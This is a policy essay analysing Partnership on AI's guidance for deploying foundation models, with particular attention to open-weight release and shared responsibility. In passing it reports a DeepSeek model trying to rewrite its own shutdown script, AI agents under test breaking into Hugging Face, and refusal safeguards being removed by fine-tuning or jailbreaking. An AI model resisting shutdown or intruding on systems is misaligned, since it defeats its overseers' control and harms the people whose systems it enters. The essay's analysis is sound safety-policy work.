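The rule on labour applies in all eleven cells. It covers the people who label training data and check a model's outputs, often as employees of outside contractors. At minimum, PAI asks developers to pay these workers more than the local living wage, or to use only contractors that do. Workers should also have clear, tested instructions, the right to opt out of tasks, and a simple way to ask questions or report problems.

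It is among the easiest guidelines to check. A researcher who knows what workers earn and has an estimate of the local living wage can work out whether a company complies, although such estimates differ. For several Open and Research cells, PAI notes that the rule fits best when a provider hires workers directly and may not be feasible for open datasets. A provider that downloads a public dataset may not know who labelled it. For some cells, PAI also recommends surveying workers and extending the rules to new kinds of labour, such as red teaming.

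### Responsible iteration

Three guidelines apply only to Frontier models. Responsible iteration means developing and releasing a model in steps, so that the company learns about its risks before they are large. For Frontier × Restricted, the minimum is as follows:

1. Before development, the company forecasts what the model will be able to do and the likely outcomes.
2. It starts development on a smaller scale, tests for risks through evaluations and red teaming, deals with what it finds and updates its forecasts.
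3. It deploys the model in limited, experimental settings and studies the effects before considering full deployment.
4. It adapts the deployment to what it has learned.

Suppose a company plans a model for long programming tasks and forecasts that it will find about half the security holes a skilled professional would. The company first trains a smaller version. If that version already finds half, the forecast for the full model was too low, and the company can strengthen its safeguards or reconsider the project before paying for the large training run. It might later give the finished model to a few security firms before offering it to everyone.

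Small-scale tests are only informative if abilities grow predictably with size. PAI treats Frontier models differently because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a small model that passes its tests is weak evidence about a large one. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, makes a similar point and concludes that companies should monitor capabilities and risks during training. PAI partly covers this by asking for red teaming throughout development. It calls responsible iteration an "emerging and less-explored guardrail", which is fair because the method's value depends so much on forecasting.

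For Closed and Research models, the web form includes instructions to start small, test and deal with the risks, but omits the initial forecast and the limited external release. Leaving out the external release makes sense for a Closed model, but a company needs the forecast just as much for a model it keeps to itself. Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist for closed frontier models lists all four steps.

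### The pre-systems card

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, limits and test results. PAI's pre-systems card would come earlier, "before research begins". It sets out the company's plans for quality management, training data, testing, safety evaluations and responsible AI practices, and describes the development team. The company should submit the card to regulators where the law requires it, and update its plans as the work proceeds.

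Outsiders can compare the finished product with the card. A company that reports its tests only after training can leave out the ones that went badly, and nobody will know it had planned them. If it listed ten evaluations beforehand and reports on seven, people can ask about the other three.

PAI says the guideline's purpose is disclosure, which only works if somebody outside the company sees the card. But the only readers the baseline mentions are regulators, and only "where required". Sharing the card with independent experts is a recommended practice. A company in a country that doesn't require it to show regulators the card could write one, keep it on file and plausibly argue that it had met the minimum.

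Belfield's proposal for disclosure before training is more detailed. It builds on promises that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. He suggests that companies share a training run's expected dates and computing power, a description of the data, and the model's expected capability level and how close that comes to any risk threshold. They would also describe how they will monitor training, where the computers are and how they will protect them. They would say which internal and external teams will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

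PAI's card overlaps with this on data and testing, but it doesn't list dates, computing power or the expected capability level, so readers might not learn how powerful a model the company was planning. They could learn this from the forecast that PAI wants under responsible iteration, but PAI doesn't ask companies to put it on the card. Belfield also points out that the items can be checked against one another. Computing power, training time and the amount of data should roughly match the capability a company predicts, and a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions.

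Companies can reasonably object that rivals could learn about their costs and release dates, that attackers could learn what to target, and that paperwork takes time. Belfield answers that companies already hold the information and can give the sensitive parts to governments alone. He thinks the identity of the testers is unlikely to be a commercial secret, since companies publish it after training anyway. This defends PAI's card fairly well, as much of the card is about testing. His answer about paperwork fits the card less well, because he has in mind a large training run that a company has already planned in detail, whereas PAI wants the card before research begins, when many decisions are still open. PAI lets companies update the card, but it commits them to less the more freely they can change it.

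The web form also includes the pre-systems card for Frontier × Closed, probably by mistake. It puts the card's description and practices under the heading for the security guideline, whereas PAI's 2024 checklist for closed frontier models has security practices there and no card. A company that uses the web form for a closed frontier model therefore gets no security practices under that heading.

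### A safety case for development

Along with the card, PAI recommends a "safety case", which it describes as "explaining why the model is safe enough to develop". A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated step. *Safety Cases* (2024) reports that six industries in the UK use the method. It groups the arguments a developer could make about an AI system into four types: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that the developer can defer to the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

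*Safety Cases* is about whether a system is safe to deploy, when developers have a model to examine. PAI's recommendation concerns an earlier decision, made before development starts, when a company has only its forecasts, its experience with earlier models and its planned precautions. If the company argues that the new model will be unable to help somebody make a bioweapon, that argument is only as reliable as its forecast of what the model can do. PAI makes the practice optional, which may be sensible because it gives no template and doesn't describe what evidence would be enough.

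*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) offers a more practical sequence. It advises developers to sketch a safety case and start collecting documentation when they plan a training run, then keep updating the case after deployment. Developers would commit not to deploy a future system until its case had passed an internal review. The early draft can lack detail because the binding decision comes later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also argues that safety cases need to cover a system's whole life, and criticises the foundations of earlier work that concentrated on deployment.

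OpenAI has since moved close to PAI's position. In September 2026, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour). OpenAI would like the documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but it calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. PAI's guidance, whose working group included an OpenAI employee, had contained the idea almost three years earlier, but only as a recommended practice. OpenAI's version is also easier to carry out, since a company deciding whether to continue a training run already has a partly trained model to test.

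### Severe risks to jobs

The guideline on labour markets appears only in Frontier × Restricted. The company should consult experts and affected communities, then set clear thresholds for when a risk to jobs is severe enough to disclose. It should then assess the likely risks, share its findings and methods, and review the thresholds regularly. The guidance also recommends working with others, including worker organisations, to reduce severe risks, but the minimum only requires informing people about them. A company could therefore meet the minimum by publishing an accurate forecast of mass redundancies, and still release the model.

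Limiting the guideline to Frontier models is hard to justify. A model's effect on employment depends on how many employers use it and for what, and employers often take years to adopt a technology. By then the model may well have dropped into the Advanced class, where the guideline doesn't apply. A cheap Advanced model that thousands of firms use for customer service could put more people out of work than an expensive Frontier model with few customers.

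### What PAI leaves to the developer

PAI tells companies to test their models but sets no pass marks. In its guideline on internal evaluation, it asks providers to address the risks they find and adapt their deployment plans "accordingly". Two companies might find that their models give useful help with malware in one attempt out of twenty. If one delayed its release by six months and the other added a filter and released its model the next day, both could say they followed the guidance.

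A single pass mark would have been hard to write because, even within the Advanced type, a test that suits a chatbot may be meaningless for a biology model. PAI also planned to offer "tactical options" later for putting the guidelines into practice. But qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "if applicable" give companies even more discretion, especially in the Specialized and Research cells.

The guidance sets the order of the stages but few deadlines. A pre-systems card comes before research, and evaluations come before release. PAI doesn't specify how many weeks external evaluators need, how soon a company should report a critical incident or how often "periodic" transparency reports should appear. Delay matters most for incident reports, because other companies may be running models with the same fault.

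PAI also leaves companies to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, but in every cell except Specialized × Research, the minimum for risk management includes defining when a model should not be released. Companies are to do this through processes such as ethics review and, for more capable models, independent safety boards. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also from October 2023, was more specific. It described companies tying particular safeguards to risk thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause if the safeguards were not in place. Under PAI's guidance, a company's rule could be that strict, or it could simply leave the decision to senior managers' judgement. The company doesn't have to publish the rule either, because sharing information about internal governance is only a recommended practice, and only for Frontier models.

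## Why does the guidance advise against open release of frontier models?

Partnership on AI gives developers who select Frontier and Open Access on its form two short paragraphs of advice and no guidelines. It recommends that providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident that they can manage the risks. It gives this advice because these models may have abilities that nobody has tested enough in use, which leaves their potential for misuse and their effects on society uncertain. It adds that open access "may become viable if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

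### The argument for waiting

PAI explained its reasoning further in its 2024 comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was consulting the public on open models. PAI wrote that open release could be riskier than closed release because nobody can reverse it and because providers struggle to monitor or moderate what people do with the model afterwards. PAI thought both problems mattered more for frontier models, given their "unknown unknowns".

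NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, explains that a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take down a set of weights, but that anyone who has already downloaded them can pass them on by other means. The French company Mistral AI released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Takedowns are still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

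A company that hosts its own model can fix a fault for every customer at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version. People who built on the old one keep its flaws until they switch.

People also bypass the safeguards on closed models, regularly finding wordings that get a chatbot to answer questions it should refuse (known as jailbreaking). NTIA replied that a model's host can respond, for instance by filtering requests, but that such measures don't work reliably on a model that other people are running.

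The case for waiting rests on the chance that a company will miss some dangers before release. A company that starts with an API can publish the weights a year later, but it can't take them back once they are out. If the two options look about equally good today, and the company expects to learn from watching the model in use, it should start with the API. This argument gets weaker as people gain experience with the model, which fits PAI's decision to make the advice temporary. Waiting also means losing whatever good the open model would have done in the meantime.

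### Why Advanced models get different treatment

PAI accepts open release of Advanced models if the provider takes the precautions PAI lists, such as red teaming and built-in safety features. But publishing an Advanced model's weights is just as permanent as publishing a frontier model's, and some Advanced models are dangerous too.

PAI's advice depends on how much people know about the model. It accepts a permanent release when the dangers are fairly familiar and asks for a delay when they are not. This position is coherent, but the moving boundary of the Frontier class undermines it.

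### The case for openness

PAI was never against open models in general. In its comments to NTIA, it supported policies that allow responsible open release, and it had endorsed a similar open letter led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). In April 2024, PAI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* noted that 65.7% of the 149 foundation models released in 2023 were open, up from 33.3% in 2021. It added that research had not yet found that open models significantly increase safety risks compared with closed ones.

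NTIA listed the main benefits of open models. Academics and small firms can take part in AI research, including safety research, without training a large model themselves. Hospitals and banks can run a model without sending confidential data to its developer. Open models also reduce a few large companies' control of the market. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer who estimated that an hour of programming help cost about $10 with a top American model and under 50 cents with one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which seeks a compromise on open models, acknowledges that specific studies of their economic impact are limited.

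Open models proved useful in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that commercial models refused to analyse the live attack material because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, sees this as a general argument for openness, since a system that stops one attack can help to stop many more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, arguing that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

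### The marginal-risk test

Supporters of openness also object to the way people often count the risks. They argue that the decision to withhold weights should depend on marginal risk, the extra danger that comes from making the weights available, and not on harms that somebody could cause just as easily with a closed model or a search engine. PAI asked NTIA to recommend special restrictions on open models only where the best available evidence showed a marginal risk.

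NTIA's own definition was stricter and had three conditions:

1. The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, including less powerful AI models.
3. It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

Suppose a company wants to publish a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails. The risk fails the first condition if closed chatbots write them just as readily, the second if old-fashioned templates fool as many people, and the third if anyone can already download a model that writes them.

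NTIA received 332 comments, and the commenters generally agreed that it should measure marginal risk but disagreed about much else. Meta (2024) argued that wide availability of American open models served the national interest. CDT (2024) based much of its case on the benefits of open-source software over three decades. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) predicted that restrictions would slow innovation and reduce competition while doing little about the risks. In its full submission, it compared open models with cars, which the government didn't ban even though they helped bank robbers escape. However, carmakers can recall faulty cars, which developers can't do with openly released models.

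In July 2024 NTIA recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It judged that no model of the time, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It wanted the government to set thresholds for action and to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it.

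NTIA acknowledged a flaw in this approach. Most research covers models that developers have already released, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. Neither a company with a truly new model nor its critics can show whether the marginal risk is low or high.

This helps reconcile two of PAI's positions that seem contradictory. It wanted governments to prove the need for restrictions on open models, but it wants developers of frontier models to prove that openness is safe. The second demand is easier to defend because it is voluntary and temporary. A frontier model is also ahead of anything people can download, so it is the kind of model most likely to meet NTIA's third condition, though it may not meet the other two. The guidance gives the same advice to a company whose model is far ahead only at composing music as to one whose model is far ahead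 at breaking into computers.

### A cell with nothing to implement

Boucher, the blogger who had complained about PAI's workshop, tried this combination on the form and concluded that the advice was a fancier way of saying "don't do that." His complaint about the form is fair, but he would prefer to let each model's users decide about safety, which does little to help others who might be harmed.

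A developer that hopes to open a frontier model eventually can follow the 22 guidelines for Frontier × Restricted in the meantime. But Partnership on AI doesn't specify which safeguards would be adequate for open release, who should judge them or how long the restricted stage should last. A company could therefore wait indefinitely or declare its safeguards adequate after a month. The three checklists that Partnership on AI published in November 2024 covered Advanced × Open, Frontier × Restricted and Frontier × Closed, so they didn't fill this gap.

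### Do safeguards survive open release?

PAI's condition is easier to assess now than in 2023, because government testers have examined several capable open models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyberattack tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and published the results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI reported that safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but not consistently enough to prevent them. AISI explained that once a developer has given up control over access, the remaining safeguards are mostly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

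The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of security holes) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to jailbreaking than other Chinese models CAISI had tested. This resistance is useful to a business that builds a product on the model, but it offers little protection against someone who can retrain it.

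ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports another test, by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. People who download the weights don't get those guardrails.

Filtering the training data is a more promising approach. Developers usually let a model learn whatever is in its data, then train it to refuse harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested removing dangerous material before training, so that the model has little hidden knowledge for later training to bring back. The filtered models resisted tampering through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after the main training.

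*Deep Ignorance* raises the question of whether this is enough. The text would fill perhaps two thousand long books, but developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so the effort is still small next to building a model. A search tool might also supply the facts the filter removed. And filtering works best for knowledge that few honest users need. In cybersecurity, finding a vulnerability to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack, so it is hard to see what a developer could leave out of the training data.

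Developers have therefore not met PAI's condition for models with strong cyber abilities, though they may be getting closer in narrow fields of dangerous knowledge. PAI's minimum guidelines for open Advanced models also include safety features that users can't easily remove or bypass. Given the same evidence, that guideline, read literally, would rule out many of the open models people use today.

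### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models' lag has shortened since 2025, at least on cyberattacks. In 2024 it was reasonable to expect the lag to grow, and Withers (2024) suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that increasing costs and secrecy might lengthen it.

AISI measured the lag in two ways. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Through most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

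Other estimates differ somewhat. *Open-weight models* brings together several published by the research group Epoch AI, and *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public from private tests.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack tests, best open model | 4–7 months |
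| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *how far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *how far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests may be more realistic, since developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. Either way, the lag is well under a year, and some of the abilities that have reached open models are dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. NTIA found the evidence insufficient when models were much weaker.

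The best open models lag behind closed ones, so most of PAI's questions would class them as Advanced rather than Frontier. The advice against open release of frontier models therefore applies mainly to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which already keep the weights of their best models private. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models come from China. No Chinese company had staff in PAI's working group. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models of its own, because otherwise developers around the world will build on Chinese ones.

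The lag does give the industry as a whole a kind of staged release, with closed models in use for some months before anyone can download an equivalent. AISI describes this as preparation time for defenders. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that open models have made it pointless to debate withholding a closed one such as Anthropic's Mythos. That goes too far, because even a few months are valuable if defenders use them to fix their systems. But nobody knows how much time withholding a model gives them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the gap between release dates doesn't measure how long an attacker or a defender takes to switch to another model.

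### What open developers now promise

Some developers of open models have begun to work out details that PAI's guidance left unspecified. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American institutes tested the model, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models. This was a staged release with outside testing, roughly as PAI recommends, but the first stage was to last eleven days at most. NTIA had quoted a view that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

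Thinking Machines, an American company, published its reasoning two weeks later, after releasing the weights of its Inkling models. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company asks whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and commits to choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". It is also researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, which suggests that it doesn't consider the problem of safeguards solved.

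DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is more specific. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it, the company assesses cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately, and places the model in one of three tiers for each:

- **Below the strongest open model:** DeepSeek can release the weights.
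- **Equal to or above the strongest open model:** release requires further analysis, precautions and approval.
- **At the global frontier:** DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines".

DeepSeek approves hosted and open release separately. It tests candidates for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service, because people who download the weights will run them that way. PAI could adopt both rules almost unchanged. The third tier also allows for a case that PAI's wording leaves out, where a developer might justify open release by showing that a model can't do serious harm even if its safeguards are removed.

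The policy is only days old, and DeepSeek will judge its own compliance. The policy's lowest tier is also weak because it measures risk against the strongest open model. If one careless company publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can then release anything weaker than that model without the extra checks. NTIA warned against this reasoning in 2024, writing that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

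## What did the 2024 revisions change?

When Partnership on AI opened the guidance for public comment, it expected to publish an updated version in spring 2024. Instead, it published a report on open models in July 2024 and three checklists in November. The July report gives duties to organisations that the 2023 guidance left out, such as websites that host models. The checklists apply this approach to only one of the guidance's twelve combinations of model and release type.

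### What the public comments asked for

According to Partnership on AI (PAI), commenters thought responsibility for safety "extends beyond model providers alone", because more people could now obtain and adapt the models. In its summaries, PAI doesn't say who commented or how many people did, so it is hard to tell how widely commenters shared this view.

Partnership on AI had already listed "Shared Responsibility" among its next steps in October 2023, when the comment period was only beginning, so the comments probably didn't change its mind.

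The 2023 guidance reached other organisations only through the provider's documentation and feedback channels. These work fairly well when developers have accounts with the provider. But the provider of an open model may never learn who has downloaded it. PAI also had no advice for the person who fine-tuned the model or the site that distributed the fine-tuned version.

### The workshop with GitHub

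PAI and GitHub held a workshop on 11 April 2024 with 50 experts from industry, academia and civil society. Bertram Lee of NTIA, which had just asked the public about open models, gave the opening remarks. In Partnership on AI's *Response to the NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), PAI had said that the workshop would explore whether open models needed risk management and how well it worked. Partnership on AI later described two main questions:

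1. How can people reduce the harm from open models without making the models less accessible, and what can they learn from other fields?
2. Who belongs to the value chain (all the actors between a model's training and its use), and which of them are best placed to carry out each measure?

For the first question, Srikumar and colleagues cite end-to-end encryption, which stops a messaging company from reading its users' messages. Critics argued that it would hide abuse, but studies found that companies can often act against abuse without seeing the content. The comparison is encouraging but only partly fits, because a messaging company still runs the service and can close an abuser's account, while the provider of a downloaded model can't do anything similar.

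The second question got a provisional answer. PAI had promised detailed takeaways before the AI summit in Seoul in May, but published them on 11 July, seven weeks after it. Srikumar and colleagues call their division of duties an "initial workshop consensus" and still list which actors suit which measures as an open question.

The acknowledgments name 23 experts who attended the workshop or reviewed the text. They include people from the ACLU and from Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, so the list comes closer to representing people whom AI harms than the 2023 working group did. GitHub is the only hosting service represented. The list includes nobody from the report's other two examples of hosting services, Hugging Face and Civitai (a site for sharing image models).

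### Who is on the map

The 2023 guidance listed six kinds of actor. Srikumar and colleagues list nine, after merging chip suppliers with cloud companies and adding four new groups. They assign measures to only four of the nine.

| Group | Examples | New in 2024? | Has measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and cloud providers | Nvidia, Google Cloud | No | No |
| Data providers | Common Crawl, LAION | No | No |
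| Model providers | Meta (Llama 3), Mistral | No | Yes |
| Hosting services | GitHub, Hugging Face, Civitai | Yes | Yes |
| Model adapters | The makers of Vicuna and Meditron, both fine-tuned from Llama | Yes | Yes |
| Application developers | Midjourney | No | Yes |
| Distribution platforms | Facebook, YouTube, Apple's App Store | Yes | No |
| Users | Finance companies, patients | No | No |
| Evaluation and operations providers | METR, MLCommons | Yes | No |

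One company can belong to several groups. Meta, for example, trains Llama, offers a chatbot based on it and owns Facebook. Companies in the same group can also have very different powers. GitHub offers model components for download, Civitai lets people run models on its site, and Hugging Face does both. A host that runs a model can see what people ask it to do.

Journalists, governments, trade unions and copyright holders are outside the chain in this scheme, but Srikumar and colleagues expect some of them to investigate harms and push for better practices.

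### The fifteen measures

Srikumar and colleagues sort their measures by whether they prevent, detect or respond to harm. Each measure has at least one primary actor, and some have secondary actors, who should "consider, adapt, or support" it.

| Stage | Measure | Primary actors | Secondary actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source training data responsibly and filter it | Providers | Adapters |
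| | Test for safety and misuse, internally and externally | Providers | Adapters, app developers |
| | Disclose AI-generated content | Providers, app developers | None |
| | Give downstream developers guidance and tools | Providers | Adapters |
| | Publish a licence that prohibits harmful uses | Providers | None |
| | Moderate hosted models | Hosts | None |
| | Add safety measures for the particular use | Adapters, app developers | None |
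| | Release the model in stages | Providers | None |
| | Build durable safeguards into the model | Providers | Adapters |
| | Release models with digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Providers | None |
| Detect | Monitor misuse, unintended uses and feedback | Providers, app developers | Adapters, hosts |
| | Set up channels for reporting incidents | Providers, hosts, app developers | Adapters |
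| Respond | Enforce consequences for breaking the rules | Hosts, app developers | None |
| | Plan for incidents and for withdrawing a model | Providers, hosts | Adapters |
| | Develop and follow standards for transparency reports | Providers, hosts, app developers | None |

Providers still have most of the work, as primary actors for twelve measures, compared with six for application developers, five for hosts and one for adapters. The adapters' share is surprisingly small, since people can remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Srikumar and colleagues explain that this part of the industry is new and may deserve closer attention as it matures.

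Eight of the ten preventive measures have a single primary actor, while all five measures for detecting and responding to harm have two or three. It is therefore fairly clear who should act before a release, but much less clear who should act afterwards.

Several measures are more demanding than the 2023 guidelines for open Advanced models. For example, providers might test a model by fine-tuning it to behave as badly as possible, to find out what an attacker could get from it. Srikumar and colleagues also pass on a suggestion that providers hold open models to a higher standard than closed ones, which would be a change of emphasis from the 2023 guidance.

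Staged release is now a separate measure. A provider could withhold the weights at first and offer an API or publish other components, such as the training data or the model's architecture. Publishing the data would let researchers check it for bias without letting anyone run the model on their own hardware. A restricted first stage still carries some risk, because someone could leak or steal the weights.

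### Non-consensual intimate imagery

Srikumar and colleagues illustrate the chain with non-consensual intimate imagery, or sexual pictures of people who haven't agreed to them. In April 2024, Partnership on AI had named this as a harm that open models might make easier to commit. Srikumar and colleagues cite a December 2023 report by the research firm Graphika, which described how AI "undressing" images had already moved from niche forums to a money-making online trade.

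Suppose somebody fine-tunes an open image model to produce fake nudes of real people and uploads it to a hosting site. Somebody else then builds a paid app on the model, and the app's customers post the pictures on social media.

The original provider could have made this harder by screening sexual material out of the training data and adding filters to the model. The advice on images of child abuse is more detailed. Providers should use hashes (short codes computed from each file) to check their data against databases of known images, and report any matches to the authorities or a body such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. They should also keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content in the training data, so that the model is less likely to learn to combine them.

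The adapter could keep the provider's filters or add its own, and the app developer could detect such images and let users report them. Neither will in this example, because the adapter wants to make fake nudes and the developer wants to sell them. These measures help against carelessness, such as when the maker of an ordinary photo editor hasn't considered how people might misuse it. Srikumar and colleagues also distinguish recklessness from deliberate misuse. They want product safety policies to address both, and they suggest that misuse may also call for public investment in preparing society for it.

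That leaves the host and the social media platforms. The host can remove the model (though not the copies people have already downloaded), hide it from search results or suspend the account that uploaded it. Hosts have some reason to act. In 2024 GitHub asked for feedback on a proposed rule about tools for making such images, which it wanted to word so as to protect valuable research. The platforms can limit the spread of the pictures, and an app store could refuse to carry the app. Srikumar and colleagues mention social media companies in their example but assign none of the fifteen measures to distribution platforms, even though these companies may be the last ones able to help the victim.

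### The authors' own doubts

Srikumar and colleagues list difficulties with nearly every measure, which makes their report more candid than the 2023 guidance. They write that licences prohibiting harmful uses are hard to enforce and conflict with the norms of open-source software, whose licences let people use a program for any purpose. Different licences may also contradict each other or be ambiguous, and somebody would have to pay for enforcement. They suggest that hosts could list the licences whose terms are clear enough to act on.

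Watermarks are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. For images, audio and video, several techniques looked promising in 2024. For text, no robust method existed for open or closed models, and developers couldn't build a watermark into a language model's weights. A company that runs a closed model can add one as the model generates text. Anyone who has downloaded a model can skip that step, so the watermark would mostly appear in text from people who don't object to it.

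Monitoring is similarly limited, because a host can watch the use of models that run on its own machines but can't see what people do with models they download. For downloaded models, it can only follow reports of abuse and make the worst models harder to find. Penalties also depend on user accounts, so they work better against people who upload models than against those who download them.

How much this matters depends on how many people run models themselves, which Srikumar and colleagues consider unclear. The number probably varies with the size of the model. Few people own machines that could run a model as large as Kimi K3, so many of its users will rely on a company that can monitor them. Many smaller models, including image generators of the kind that people use to make fake nudes, run on fairly cheap hardware.

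For certain models, hosts could also review the documentation before anyone can download them. Srikumar and colleagues warn that this would be awkward for developers who update their work often and might turn a host from a neutral platform into a publisher. Both concerns are legitimate, but they are also what one would expect from a hosting company, and GitHub co-hosted the workshop. The report therefore includes this review only as an option and mainly proposes dealing with complaints afterwards.

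### The November 2024 checklists

On 26 November 2024 PAI published checklists for Advanced × Open, Frontier × Restricted and Frontier × Closed. The Advanced × Open checklist reprints the fifteen measures from July almost word for word. These measures are addressed to four kinds of organisation, and they appear in place of the 19 guidelines that the web form gives for an open Advanced model, which are all addressed to the provider.

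PAI merged some guidelines, split others and dropped several, so comparing the totals understates the difference. The checklist combines internal evaluation, external evaluation and red teaming in one measure. It has no measure for paying data workers a living wage, assessing effects on human rights or reporting environmental impacts. It also omits the guideline on risk management, including rules on when not to release a model.

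PAI probably didn't mean to abandon these subjects. The workshop was about the misuse of open models, so its participants had little reason to discuss wages or carbon emissions. *From Code to Consumer*, a July 2024 PAI post, also describes the new report as complementing the guidance. The omissions did no harm in a supplement, but they matter more in a document called a checklist, because a company may read only the checklist.

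The checklist also has no baseline practices. On the web form, the minimum for Advanced × Open includes giving outside researchers access to the model and publishing a licence that prohibits harmful uses. In the checklist, providers "can" do these things. The checklist uses "could" or "should" for other measures, and Partnership on AI doesn't explain whether the choice of verb matters, so a company can't easily tell when it has done enough.

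In July 2026 the web form still had the 19 guidelines, so PAI was offering two sets of advice for the same type of release. A careful provider would follow both, using the form to set its own minimum and the checklist to see what to expect from others.

The Frontier × Restricted checklist changed much less. Partnership on AI (PAI) kept all 22 guidelines, with their baseline and recommended practices, and addressed them to the provider alone. This is partly reasonable, because a company that keeps the weights can do many of the jobs that several organisations share when a model is open. But other firms build products on restricted models too. In October 2024, PAI held an online workshop with MLCommons, a group that develops tests for AI systems. According to PAI's *AI Safety in Practice*, participants recommended that adapters test a model again after fine-tuning it, and that companies building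 it into products keep re-testing as the model changes. Both ideas apply to models behind an API, but the checklist PAI published a month later includes neither.

The announcement of the checklists is the most recent publication on Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page for the guidance.

### Sharing responsibility

The strongest reason for involving more organisations is that some can do things the provider can't. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) had already argued that some interventions work better at "choke points downstream" of the model. For example, a host can remove a harmful adaptation that the original provider may not even know exists. The map may also be useful to governments. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* says that policymakers often understand control through an API better than open collaboration among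 many developers.

PAI gives several roles the same job, so each organisation may leave the work to another. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing studies which suggest that responsibility can end up "falling through the cracks" in a complicated chain. Pi, in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance*, found a related problem in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The rules don't clearly separate the companies that train models from those that deploy them, which Pi warns can make it unclear who is accountable. PAI avoids that mistake by defining the roles.

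In September 2024, BSA, a trade group for software companies, responded to draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. BSA argued that developers can't always monitor their models after release, and can't always feasibly ask distributors to monitor misuse and report back. The first point is true of downloaded models. But if regulators accept both points, nobody has to look for misuse, even where a distributor runs the model and could easily do so.

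PAI's documents are inconsistent about the role of hosts. In July, PAI listed hosts as secondary actors for monitoring. The November checklist omits them from the actors for that measure, although the text below it still tells them to monitor. The checklist also lists them as both primary and secondary actors for incident reporting. These are small editing mistakes, but a host could use them as an excuse to avoid the work.

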